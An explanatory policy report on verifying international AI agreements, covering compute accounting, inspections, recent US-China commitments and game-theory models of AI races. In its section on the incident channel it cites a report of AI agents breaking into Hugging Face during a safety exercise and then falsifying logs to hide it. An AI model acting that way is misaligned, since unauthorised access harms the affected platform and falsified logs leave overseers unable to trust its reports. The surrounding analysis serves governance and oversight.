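# Why States Would or Would Not Share Monitoring Data and Accept Inspections under AI Agreements

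## What would states have to reveal, and who would check it?

In an international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI), two or more states accept rules on how they and the companies on their territory develop, test or use AI systems. The case for such agreements rests on dangers that cross borders, such as AI that helps terrorists obtain weapons of mass destruction, or AI that escapes human control. One state acting alone may do little to prevent either. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research institute RAND, that a state that makes its own developers take care weakens its own industry and may still be harmed by a careless rival's system.

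A government that holds back will therefore want to know whether the others are holding back too. Verification means judging, from evidence, whether a party is keeping an agreement. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for any process that lets member states assess each other's compliance, which would include both spy satellites and on-site inspections. The evidence is monitoring data, such as chip inventories, electricity use, computing logs, test results and incident reports.

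Much of that evidence concerns compute, the processing power that developers use to train or run AI models. Engineers measure it in operations (single arithmetical steps) or chip-hours (one chip working for one hour). A training run is the computing job that produces or improves a model, and for the most advanced models it occupies thousands of specialised chips for months. Proposals for verification rely on compute because chips, unlike algorithms, are physical objects that an inspector can count and seal in a room.

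### How one state watches another

States have long monitored each other without asking permission, using satellites, intercepted signals and other tools they can operate without the other side's help. Diplomats call these tools national technical means. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, the United States and Russia have collected most of their evidence on nuclear treaties this way, and since the 1980s have used data exchanges and on-site inspections to confirm it. In an article of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which the arms control analyst Krepon reproduces, each side promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means.

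This method is poorly suited to AI. Satellite images can show a large data centre and the power lines that feed it, but not whether the chips inside are being used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions. Harack and colleagues doubt that even skilled hacking and espionage would give a state reliable, continuing access to the details of a rival's computing. An AI agreement would therefore depend more than a missile treaty does on the monitored state's willingness to hand over evidence.

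Some of that evidence would come from inspections. Routine inspections cover sites a state has declared. A challenge inspection takes place at short notice at a site another party suspects. The fullest model for challenge inspections is the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*. Under the annex, the accusing state names the site and its concern. The accused state learns the location at least 12 hours before the inspectors reach its border, and must let them inside the site's perimeter no later than 108 hours after they arrive there. No citizen of the accusing or accused state may serve on the team.

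Once inside, the inspectors work under managed access, which lets the host shield secrets unrelated to the agreement. The host may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers, or limit inspectors to a certain number of buildings of their choice. It must then make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it hides does not violate the agreement.

Two features of this procedure would work poorly for AI. First, the host can switch off its computers, which are incidental to inspecting a chemical plant but are the very thing inspectors would need to examine in a data centre. Second, the procedure can tolerate a delay of some days because chemical inspectors can still take samples of soil and waste water. A computing job leaves no such traces, so there may be little left to inspect unless somebody recorded the job while it ran, in a form that the host cannot secretly alter.

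### A ladder of agreements

What a state must reveal depends on what it has promised. An inspector can't check a promise as vague as "make AI safe". Part of the aim of *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by American, Chinese and other researchers, is therefore to turn broad goals into concrete claims that someone can check. The table lists five possible agreements, from least to most restrictive.

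| Agreement | Monitoring data it needs | Who holds the data | What a rival could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification of serious incidents | What went wrong, in which system, and whether the harm can spread | AI companies and cloud operators; the government only if they report to it | Weaknesses that nobody has repaired yet; how well the state watches its own companies |
| Declaration of large training runs | Planned runs, chip inventories, computing logs | AI companies (plans), cloud operators (logs), chip makers (sales), government (military and intelligence sites) | How much compute the state can muster, how fast, and when new models are due |
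| Shared test results | Scores, and proof that the tested model is the one in use | AI companies and government testing bodies | What the model can do and where its safeguards fail |
| Cap on compute | The same as for declarations, with stronger proof that no large run is hidden | The same holders, with less room to exempt military sites | Something close to a map of the country's computing |
| Halt | All of the above, and what the chips still in use are doing | The same holders, and research staff | Daily use of AI across the economy and perhaps the security services |

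The least demanding arrangement is one that the United States and China have recently discussed. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, report a proposal for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. It would not require any restraint, but governments may not have the data to send. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* (an October 2026 article on what such a channel should contain), note that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. Notification is also hard to verify, because a year without reports from a rival could mean either that nothing happened or that it didn't disclose what did.

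Sharing test results raises different problems, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) divides into three parts: the testers must have the right model, the test must not leak either side's secrets, and it must measure something that matters. Testers may need to keep their questions secret because a test for knowledge of biological weapons may itself contain such knowledge (Harack, 2026, *AI Verification*), and because a developer who sees the questions in advance can train a model to pass them. The third rung can therefore involve more sensitive material than the fourth. Counting chips for a cap shows a rival how large an industry is, but proper testing requires some form of access to the model, the most valuable thing the company owns.

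Moving from declarations to a cap on compute is a large step politically, but a smaller one in terms of the data states must reveal. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose a cap under which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of training. To show that nobody carried out an undeclared run above some size, a monitor must search the same places and read the same logs as it would to show that nobody carried out any run above that size. But a missed violation does more harm under a cap, because the deceived party has held back its own developers while the other side cheated, as well as losing the warning a declaration would have given. It will therefore demand more certainty, which requires more access.

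What monitors must check under a halt depends largely on which uses of AI stay legal. Scher and colleagues want to stop dangerous advances while people keep using today's AI, so data centres would keep running and a monitor would have to distinguish serving an old model from training a new one. A complete shutdown would be easier to check, since idle chips draw little power, but hardly any government would agree to it. Kimmel, a former US diplomat, discusses a scenario called Plan A in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, with declarations of compute followed by a pause in training by 2029. He warns that China may see such proposals as a covert way to contain its rise.

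None of the more demanding verification measures is ready for use. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after about five years of serious effort. They think states can already share knowledge of AI risks, if the sender accepts that it might be misused.

### One agreement in detail

Most of the difficulties of AI inspection already appear at the second rung. *Proving the Negative*, by Daley (2026), the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, describes an agreement between the United States and China. Its central rule is that each country must declare in advance any training run above a set amount of compute, and must forbid any run of that size that is not declared and monitored. Neither side has to slow down, but each learns that its rival is building something large before the result appears.

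In rough outline, the agreement would have each country require by law that AI companies, cloud providers and operators of large computing clusters keep tamper-evident records. A technical secretariat run jointly by the two governments would receive a narrow selection of those records and compare them with chip inventories and other monitoring. If the figures did not match, it would ask for managed access to the site. The two governments would agree beforehand on what counts as a serious breach and what the consequences would be.

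The comparison with chip inventories is a form of bookkeeping that specialists call compute accounting. Take an invented case. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 21.6 million chip-hours to spend in 90 days (10,000 × 24 × 90). Suppose that the secretariat can confirm what the chips were doing for 20 million of them. That leaves 1.6 million unexplained. If a run at the threshold needs 5 million chip-hours, this site cannot have hidden one by itself. But four such sites have 6.4 million unexplained chip-hours between them, and developers can spread one training run over several data centres. The test therefore has to cover the whole country:

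*total chip-hours available − chip-hours confirmed < chip-hours needed for a forbidden run*

The first term is accurate only if the inventory is complete, since an unlisted warehouse of chips could add a great deal of computing power that the total would miss. Baker and colleagues divide verification into confirming that declared computing was what its owner claimed and confirming that no undeclared computing took place, whether in known data centres or hidden ones. Scher and Thiergart expect that tracking chips from the factory onward will work better than searching for secret buildings, and that a monitor may have to watch sites with as few as 5,000 chips.

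A monitor could learn much more than these figures. According to Daley, checking a single declaration could reveal how quickly a state can mobilise its compute, where the bottlenecks are, which facilities do national-security work, and how a leading laboratory organises its most valuable process. Specialists call this the transparency–security trade-off, because evidence good enough to prove compliance may also give a rival an advantage. The governments that would sign start out with hardly any of this information. Companies hold most of it, and they fear their competitors at least as much as they fear a foreign state.

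A joint secretariat is only one option for checking compliance. A state could instead send its own officials, as Washington and Moscow did under their nuclear treaties, or rely on an international body like the one for chemical weapons. Its intelligence services would keep watching in any case. The inspectors need not also impose penalties. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, inspects nuclear sites and reports violations to the UN Security Council, but cannot impose sanctions itself. Daley's secretariat would likewise establish the facts and leave the response to the two governments. It would also have to work quickly, because a report of a forbidden training run comes too late to serve as a warning once the developer has trained and copied the model.

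### Three separate decisions

A state asked to accept verification has to decide whether to join the agreement, whether to disclose truthfully once it has joined, and whether to admit inspectors who can test what it has disclosed. Governments have often answered these questions differently, as the treaty histories in *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) show. Russia stopped inspections under New START, its treaty with the United States on long-range nuclear weapons, in 2022 and suspended its participation the next year, but said it would still respect the treaty's limits. The Soviet Union joined the ban on biological weapons, then broke it with a secret programme that defectors later exposed. The United States, also a member of that ban, rejected a proposed verification method because it feared exposing proprietary information.

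The answers differ because some measures require states to give up more than others. Under Daley's agreement, a state that expects the race to continue gives up fairly little by joining, since it loses surprise but keeps its freedom to build. Daley concedes that a state that expects a short lead to bring lasting victory would have little reason to sign. A truthful declaration gives away more, because the rival learns when to expect a new model, but the government still controls what it writes down. It loses some of that control when it admits inspectors, and even a state with nothing to hide about its training runs may have many other secrets at the same site. Inspectors notice things that nobody meant to show them, and Harack observes that they cannot prove afterwards that they have forgotten them.

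A government might also do the opposite, welcoming inspectors at the sites it declares while leaving one site off the list. It would then look more open than an honest state that declares every site but refuses inspections. Whether a state admits inspectors is therefore weak evidence of whether it is cheating, unless the inspectors can also visit sites it has not declared.

Even a government that wants to disclose truthfully can report only what it knows, and the American and Chinese governments both know less than the agreement would require. American companies have no general federal duty to tell the government about incidents, as Lee and Hedlin note. The Chinese government has broad authority over its technology companies, but it divides AI supervision among the internet regulator, the industry and science ministries, the planning commission and other bodies. Either government could therefore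 declare every training run it knew of and still send the secretariat an incomplete list.

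## What have governments agreed to share about AI so far?

Between November 2024 and November 2026, the United States and China made five commitments to each other about AI, all at or around meetings of their presidents. None requires either side to hand over monitoring data at a stated threshold or lets anyone check what the other side does. Neither government has yet promised the other even a partial list of its training runs. The channel for reporting AI incidents comes closest, because it gives a government somewhere to send a warning.

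| Date | Commitment | What each side must tell the other | What remains undefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | People keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons | Nothing | How much of the work leading up to the decision AI may do |
| May 2026 | Hold an official dialogue on AI | Nothing | What the dialogue is for, beyond better governance of AI |
| September 2026 | Exchange views on AI's risks and benefits | Its views, but no particular data | Which risks matter most |
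| September 2026 | Set up a channel for AI incidents | Not stated | What counts as an incident, who sends the alert, what happens next |
| November 2026 | Keep humans involved in major military decisions (by the American account) | Nothing | What "major" and "involved" mean |

### The first promises

President Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, as Centrum.cz's Czech news report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes. Neither leader gave up much, since neither had announced any wish to leave that decision to a machine. Outsiders would also struggle to check the promise, because the evidence lies in command procedures and software that both states guard closely. Even if a president still gave the order, an AI system that sorts the radar data and ranks the options could shape the outcome. The statement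 is more useful as a public standard that makes it awkward for either government to defend such automation later.

Broader talks about AI went slowly. American and Chinese officials met once under Biden, in Geneva in May 2024. Donald Trump and Xi discussed AI again at their Beijing summit in May 2026, and South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) reported soon afterwards that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue. The newspaper said both governments worried that terrorists and criminal gangs would misuse AI.

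Specialists disagreed about how much the summit had achieved. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, thought it had helped bring AI into a more pragmatic framework for strategic dialogue. The sociologist Junmin Wang, writing in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, called it almost unfruitful on science and technology. Both can be right, because agreeing to talk is progress even though it discloses nothing about either country's computing. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the two governments' accounts of the summit and found that they meant different things by the stability they both claimed. Such ambiguity helps leaders leave a summit satisfied, but it would be a poor basis for inspections, because both sides need to know in advance what would count as a breach.

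### The dialogue and the incident channel

On 20 September, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese Vice Premier, He Lifeng, agreed to set up a formal dialogue with an "incident line". Bessent said the two sides would next discuss protocols so that they could agree on the main dangers. His examples, reported in *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*, were uncontrollable agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) and non-state hackers. According to a Chinese Commerce Ministry statement in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, the two men lead the dialogue and held its first session during trade consultations that week.

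After the presidents' summit in Washington a few days later, each government published a few lines on AI. The American text is in The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints it beside the version from China's State Council. Both versions describe a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and an agreement to set up a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. They differ on the date of the next meeting, which the Americans expected "by November 2026" and the Chinese "in November 2026".

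The American and Chinese texts also use different names for the technology. The American text uses "SI", for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, and says the two leaders agreed to use it. The Chinese text uses "AI". When asked about this, China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports. The difference is harmless while both names refer to the same thing, but the two governments would have to resolve it before anyone could draft a definition of a reportable incident.

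These commitments require little. A government can exchange views without providing any figures, and it can establish a channel by naming a contact person, even if it never uses the channel. On the day of the announcement, Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had said which incidents would qualify or what kind of notice each side would give. More than seven weeks later, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

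Several specialists suggested possible thresholds to the American broadcaster VOA. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on incidents that seriously harm people or the economy, such as an AI system accidentally attacking a hospital's computers and forcing it to close. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI.

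VOA cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise, then falsified logs to hide what they had done. The United States would have had to tell China about this under Triolo's trigger, but might not have under Chan's unless the break-in had done serious damage. Governments will probably find Chan's higher threshold easier to accept because it exposes fewer of their weaknesses, but a rival would then hear about an uncontrolled system only after it had done serious damage. Falsified logs are a problem at any threshold, since companies would rely on their logs to work out what to report.

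Triolo also said that each government would first need a domestic system that requires the large AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold and assign technical staff. He thought the channel could remain useful in periods of tension, but would last only if it protected sensitive information.

Washington and Beijing have some experience with channels of this sort. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) lists two military meetings in November 2026, one on crisis communications and one on unsafe encounters at sea. But an AI channel depends on voluntary disclosure in a way that a naval one does not. Both crews know when two warships nearly collide, so a naval channel only has to carry the explanations, whereas perhaps only one company knows when an AI system escapes control inside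 a laboratory. Even the naval side moves slowly. The two militaries were still working on a memorandum on accident prevention in November, amid differing views within the American administration.

### The missing November round

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use their next session to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would be the most substantial exchange so far, but it would reveal much less than sharing test results. A government can explain how it tests for knowledge of biological weapons without saying which of its companies' models have that knowledge.

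Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but the AI dialogue does not seem to have convened there. Gilad Abiri's Caixin commentary *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ran on 24 November with a caption that still listed the next round as due that month. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese outlet UDN, gave the date as 27 November and described preparations under the two countries' trade consultations. Abiri wanted the talks to turn to what developers must do before they release a system.

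It is unclear whether the officials met that day, because by 5 December neither government appeared to have confirmed the meeting or published a result. They may have postponed it, or met without announcing it. A private meeting could still help data sharing, since a government may be more willing to describe an embarrassing accident if the description stays out of the newspapers, but outsiders could not tell whether the exchange was useful.

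Expectations were low. According to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, said September's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship could accommodate. He argued that China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation. Other specialists would have counted the November round as a success if the two sides had just told each other about recent incidents and how they assess the risks.

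### A promise about military decisions

The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said on American television that the presidents had also agreed that humans should be involved in military AI decisions. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him describing at least two different promises. He said humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", which would cover a drone selecting a target. He also said AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", which might still allow a drone to select a target on its own. He then said that no major operation should be launched without a human being involved, a condition that a general could meet with one signature at the start of a campaign.

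VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. According to the Chinese account summarised in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. Centrum.cz reports that the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems. China may therefore not consider itself bound by what Bessent described.

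TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* observes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Monitoring would be difficult even with goodwill on both sides. Satellite images of a missile strike can't show whether a person or a program approved it. The proof would be in the command software and its records, which an army has strong reasons to keep from its main rival. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, who agrees with the two presidents on human control, told VOA that there are still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war. Without them, it is hard to say which decisions the rule needs to cover, let alone what evidence would show that a human made them.

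### What the leaders say about rules

At the White House on 24 September, Xi said that the United States and China had a responsibility to keep AI under human control, according to Financial Express' *US-China talks*, and he said much the same in Shenzhen. The phrase sets no limits and doesn't mention outside checks. Chinese officials have been more specific about who should govern AI. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, called the dialogue with Washington an "important pathway" but wants the United Nations to have the central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

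Trump's remarks are harder to reconcile. After talking to Xi on 19 November, he said that safeguards, at least minimal ones, were positive. When a reporter asked what minimal meant, he said that he and Xi had not discussed definitions (iDNES.cz, *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*). Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report in which he said that both leaders want regulations. Yet VOA reports that on the same trip he told the Asia-Pacific summit that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation".

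He may accept rules that each country writes for itself and reject any that an international body would impose. That reading fits all three remarks. If it is correct, he would accept an incident channel but not the UN role that Beijing wants. An inspectorate run jointly by the two governments would fall somewhere between the two, and he has not commented on one.

Bessent believes American laboratories must keep their technological lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers use in cyberattacks. An administration that holds this view will not agree to a halt or to a cap that lets China catch up. It could still agree to declare large training runs, since declaring them slows nobody down. Bessent has also said that the companies "can slow down anytime they want to", which leaves restraint to company managers and gives governments nothing to verify. Washington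 kept competing with China around the talks, tightening its restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

### Researchers and other countries

Unofficial work has gone further than the diplomacy. The joint paper by Shih and colleagues, whose twelve authors come from the United States, China and Europe, appeared on 24 November, while the governments were preparing their next round. It groups ways of checking an AI commitment into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. These rely, roughly, on institutions that supervise the developer, technical proof that a specific claim is true, and equipment in the data centre. The paper treats the three approaches as complementary, which seems right because each has gaps that another can fill. For example, a meter on the chips may record every operation but reveal little about the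 purpose of a training run, which a supervisor may understand even without knowing about a second site.

Shih and colleagues also want research and development on verification that both countries trust. If American engineers alone designed a monitoring device for Chinese data centres, Chinese officials would suspect that it was built for spying, and the Americans would suspect the same of a Chinese device. Building and testing it together would remove some of that suspicion before anyone had to decide whether to install it. Shih and colleagues cannot commit either government to anything, but their paper shows that Chinese and Western specialists can describe the problem in the same terms, even though their governments have not agreed on what to call the technology.

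Other governments share some information, but mostly with partners. In November 2024 the United States, Britain, Japan, the European Union and six other members founded a network of AI safety institutes, which are public bodies that study and test advanced models. China was not a founder. For their first joint test, the institutes used a version of Llama, which Meta had already released for anyone to download. The test helped them compare their methods without requiring any company to give access to a secret model.

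China has been building its own group of partners. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization focused on spreading AI's benefits and coordinating rules, and a year later China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations at a conference in Shanghai. Most of them are in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026). Neither group has yet had to deal with the difficult case, in which a state shows sensitive data to a rival that could use it to overtake that state.

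### How much the promises reveal

It is tempting to take five commitments in two years as a sign that the two governments are becoming willing to be watched. Some simple arithmetic shows why that would be a mistake. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that a government is willing or unwilling to accept inspections one day. A willing government would almost certainly agree to an incident channel, say with a probability of 0.95. An unwilling one would probably agree as well, say with a probability of 0.90, because the channel obliges it to do nothing. After the government agrees, the probability that it is willing becomes:

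*(0.95 × 0.5) ÷ (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.90 × 0.5) ≈ 0.51*

The observer has learned almost nothing. Now suppose the government lets foreign inspectors into a data centre, which a willing government would do with probability 0.6 and an unwilling one with probability 0.1. The same calculation then gives a probability of about 0.86 that the government is willing. These numbers are invented, but with any numbers, an action is informative only if a government that dislikes inspections would be much less likely to take it.

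The September commitments are even weaker evidence, because they came as part of a trade deal. China's Commerce Ministry counts the agreement on AI among the results of economic talks, and the same summit produced tariff reductions on $30 billion of goods in each direction. Either government might have agreed to discuss AI mainly to protect the tariff truce. The link to trade may still make the dialogue last longer, since walking out could put the trade gains at risk.

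None of this is evidence that the two governments are unwilling to go further, since a state that meant to do so would probably begin with the same easy steps. McGuire has doubts, but thinks talks can help both sides understand the risks and build some confidence. More demanding steps would be better evidence of their intentions. A government could require its companies to report incidents, or publish the threshold at which it will alert the other side. The strongest evidence would be a warning about an accident that its rival had not already discovered, because the government would be admitting a weakness it could have kept quiet.

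## Why would rival states agree to be watched at all?

Inspections cost money and expose secrets, so a state accepts them only to get something in return. It may want its rival to hold back, and need evidence that the rival is doing so. Or it may just want notice of what the rival is about to build. If it wants neither, better inspection technology won't persuade it. Daley writes in the online magazine War on the Rocks that verification can't create a shared interest in restraint if none exists. Whether two rivals have such an interest depends on what each expects to gain by racing, and several researchers have tried to work this out for AI with small payoff tables.

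### One payoff separates two games

Suppose two states each choose whether to restrain their AI development or race. The table gives one state's payoff for each combination of choices, on an invented scale where higher is better. The rival faces the same payoffs.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State restrains | 3 | 0 |
| State races | 4 in a prisoner's dilemma, 2 in a stag hunt | 1 |

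If a state gets 4 by racing alone, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. The state does better by racing whatever its rival does, because it gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. The rival reasons the same way, so both race and get 1, although both would have got 3 by holding back.

If the payoff for racing alone falls to 2, perhaps because a rushed AI system might escape its makers' control, the game becomes a stag hunt, named after a story about hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. Each state now prefers restraint if its rival shows restraint, but still prefers to race if its rival races, because a payoff of 1 is better than 0. The states can therefore settle into either mutual restraint or a race, and in both cases neither state has a reason to change course on its own.

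In the stag hunt, evidence is enough to change a state's behaviour. If a state thinks its rival will choose restraint with probability *q*, its expected payoff is 3*q* from restraint and 2*q* + (1 − *q*) from racing, so it should choose restraint when *q* is above one half. A state that starts at 40% will race, but if inspections raise its confidence to 70%, it will hold back without being threatened. It also has a good reason to let inspectors in, since it doesn't want to cheat and gains when its rival believes that.

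In a prisoner's dilemma, a state that can verify its rival's restraint learns only that it can safely cheat. Monitoring helps if it exposes cheating early enough for the rival to start racing too. Suppose each state gets 3 if both show restraint, 1 if both race, and 4 if it cheats undetected. If monitoring exposes cheating in time with probability *d*, the cheater's expected payoff is 4 − 3*d*, which is less than 3 once *d* exceeds one third. Inspections would therefore have to be quick, and somebody would have to act on the findings. Each state would also prefer to watch its rival without being watched.

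### Two RAND models of the race

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, build a game of this kind for RAND. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that could replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. In the model, two countries each choose a normal pace of development or a faster one that neglects safety, and exactly one of them reaches AGI first. A country that accelerates alone is more likely to win. But if either accelerates, both bear the same cost, which represents the risks of misuse, loss of control and war. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when:

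*(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c*

Here *A* is the payoff for coming first, *B* the payoff for coming second, *x* the chance that a country at the normal pace beats one that accelerates, and *c* the shared cost.

Suppose that coming first is worth 100, coming second is worth 20, and *x* is 20%. Accelerating alone then raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to 80%. That increase of 30 percentage points, multiplied by the difference of 80 between first and second place, is worth 24. If the added danger, which both countries share, counts as a loss of 10, both race. If it counts as a loss of 40, they are in a stag hunt. So despite its title, the paper by Abraham and colleagues shows that the race is a prisoner's dilemma only if governments think the gain from getting ahead exceeds the added danger.

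We can also use these payoffs to calculate how good monitoring would have to be. In the stag hunt, a country should restrain itself once its confidence in its rival's restraint exceeds the left side of the formula divided by the shared cost, *c*. That threshold is 60% when *c* is 40 (24 ÷ 40), but only 10% when *c* is 240. Two governments that are very afraid of the technology could therefore manage with weaker inspections than two that are mildly worried.

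In a second version of the model, AGI may arrive in any of many rounds, and the countries earn something from ordinary AI until it does. Cooperation is easier in this version while AGI seems far away. With the numbers above and a shared cost of 10, if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, joint restraint must earn each country about 1.6 more per round than accelerating alone would. If the chance is 50%, it must earn 14 more. Restraint seems unlikely to earn more at all, since companies that move faster usually have better products to sell.

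The most important assumption for an agreement is that both countries see the same payoffs. Suppose Washington puts the shared cost at 10 and Beijing puts it at 40. Beijing would hold back if Washington did, but Washington will race regardless, so Beijing races too. One government's low estimate is therefore enough to prevent an agreement. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption among their model's limits. They also note that China may care less than the United States about building the most advanced models and more about spreading AI through its economy, which would make coming first less valuable to China.

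*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026), another RAND paper, models the United States and China with a different hostile option, sabotage. In the first game, cooperation brings the most economic growth, but each side's best choice is to sabotage the other. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that might follow an AGI breakthrough, repeated encounters, and preemptive strikes, and each addition makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation can become possible when the model includes dangers that build up over time, such as misuse or AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend. That cooperation would support nonproliferation, which might not require either power to slow down.

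Root's first result depends on sabotage being worthwhile. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, criticises a related theory in which the threat of sabotage keeps either country from bidding for dominance. The essay argues that the threat is not credible because neither country could strike hard enough without using nuclear weapons. If that is right, the temptation in Root's first game is smaller than it looks. But if the threat is credible, monitoring becomes harder to accept, because a rival could use a list of data centres to choose targets.

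### How much is a lead worth?

Neither model can determine the actual payoffs. The case for refusing monitoring starts from the idea that the first state with superintelligence (AI far better than humans at almost everything) would gain a decisive military advantage. A leading state that believed this would expect monitoring to remove the element of surprise and a cap to prevent its victory.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the premise that a lead in AI could be decisive and consider what else follows from it. A lead can be decisive only if AI improves too fast for others to catch up and can defeat a nuclear deterrent. A rival that expected this would have reason to attack the project, or steal from it, before it was finished. The developers would have very little time to learn how to control a system that could, by assumption, overpower any army. Even if they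 learned to control it, the few people in charge would have the same advantage over their own country as over foreign ones. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma, and that racing defeats its own purpose.

Their argument shows that racing is very dangerous, but they give an example in which a state might still think waiting is worse. In it, the United States believes it has a 90% chance of controlling a superintelligence if it builds one. It also believes that if it waits, there is a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers equally disastrous whether or not China controls the system. It therefore builds, accepting a 10% risk of disaster to avoid a 20% risk. Monitoring could reverse that decision. If inspections persuaded Washington that the chance of a Chinese superintelligence was only 5%, waiting would be safer.

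Katzke and Futerman also think that inspections could be far from perfect and still be enough, because mutual restraint is so much better than a race. Their illustrative payoffs are 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for restraining alone (reading their table in the order their argument requires). With these payoffs, a state should restrain itself if it sees more than a one in nine chance that its rival will. But they also assume that states regard being at a rival's mercy as a worst case, like human extinction, and a payoff of 0 hardly reflects that. If the payoff for restraining alone were -50, the state would need to be 86% sure of its rival's restraint. Weak inspections are therefore enough only if restraining alone is not much worse than a mutual race.

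*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, calculates how likely disaster must be before a state prefers restraint to building alone. If winning brings a benefit *W* and disaster does harm *D*, restraint is better when the probability of disaster exceeds *W* ÷ (*W* + *D*). A government that considers disaster nine times as bad as winning is good should hold back if that probability is over 10%, provided its rival does too. The weak point is the ratio of *D* to *W*, because, as one commenter notes, a leader who hopes superintelligence will save them from ageing may value winning very highly. If the benefit of winning exceeds the harm of losing and disaster seems unlikely enough, both sides prefer racing to mutual restraint, so there is no restraint to monitor.

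The most serious objection to the stag-hunt view concerns races that have already begun. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that fear of a shared disaster will not stop them. A state deciding whether to deploy its AI compares going first with letting its rival go first. The disaster would hit both states either way, so it cancels out of the comparison. Suppose that the prize is worth 80 and goes entirely to the winner, deployment costs 10, and there is a 50% chance of a disaster that costs each state 100. Going first is worth 40 − 50 − 10 = −20, and letting the rival go first is worth −50, so the state deploys even though it expects a net loss. It still deploys if the disaster costs 1,000, because the figures become −470 and −500.

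The pressure to race grows if each government thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's. The worse the disaster a government fears, the more reason it then has to go first, so the most frightened government may hurry the most. Bessent's view that an American lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models follows a similar logic.

Tan disagrees with Abraham and colleagues less than it seems. In the RAND model, too, the shared loss cancels out when the rival is already accelerating, which is why a mutual race is stable. Tan's comparison leaves out the case in which neither side deploys. With the numbers above, that case would be worth 0 to each side, which is better than −20. A government's choice depends on whether it still believes its rival might stop, and monitoring could give it grounds for that belief.

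Tan agrees that monitoring would calm the early stages of a race, because a leader that can see its rival is years behind has time to be careful. Near the end, monitoring could be dangerous, because a laggard that learns its rival is about to finish may deploy an unsafe system in desperation. An agreement could therefore work for years and then fail in the final stage, when it is most needed.

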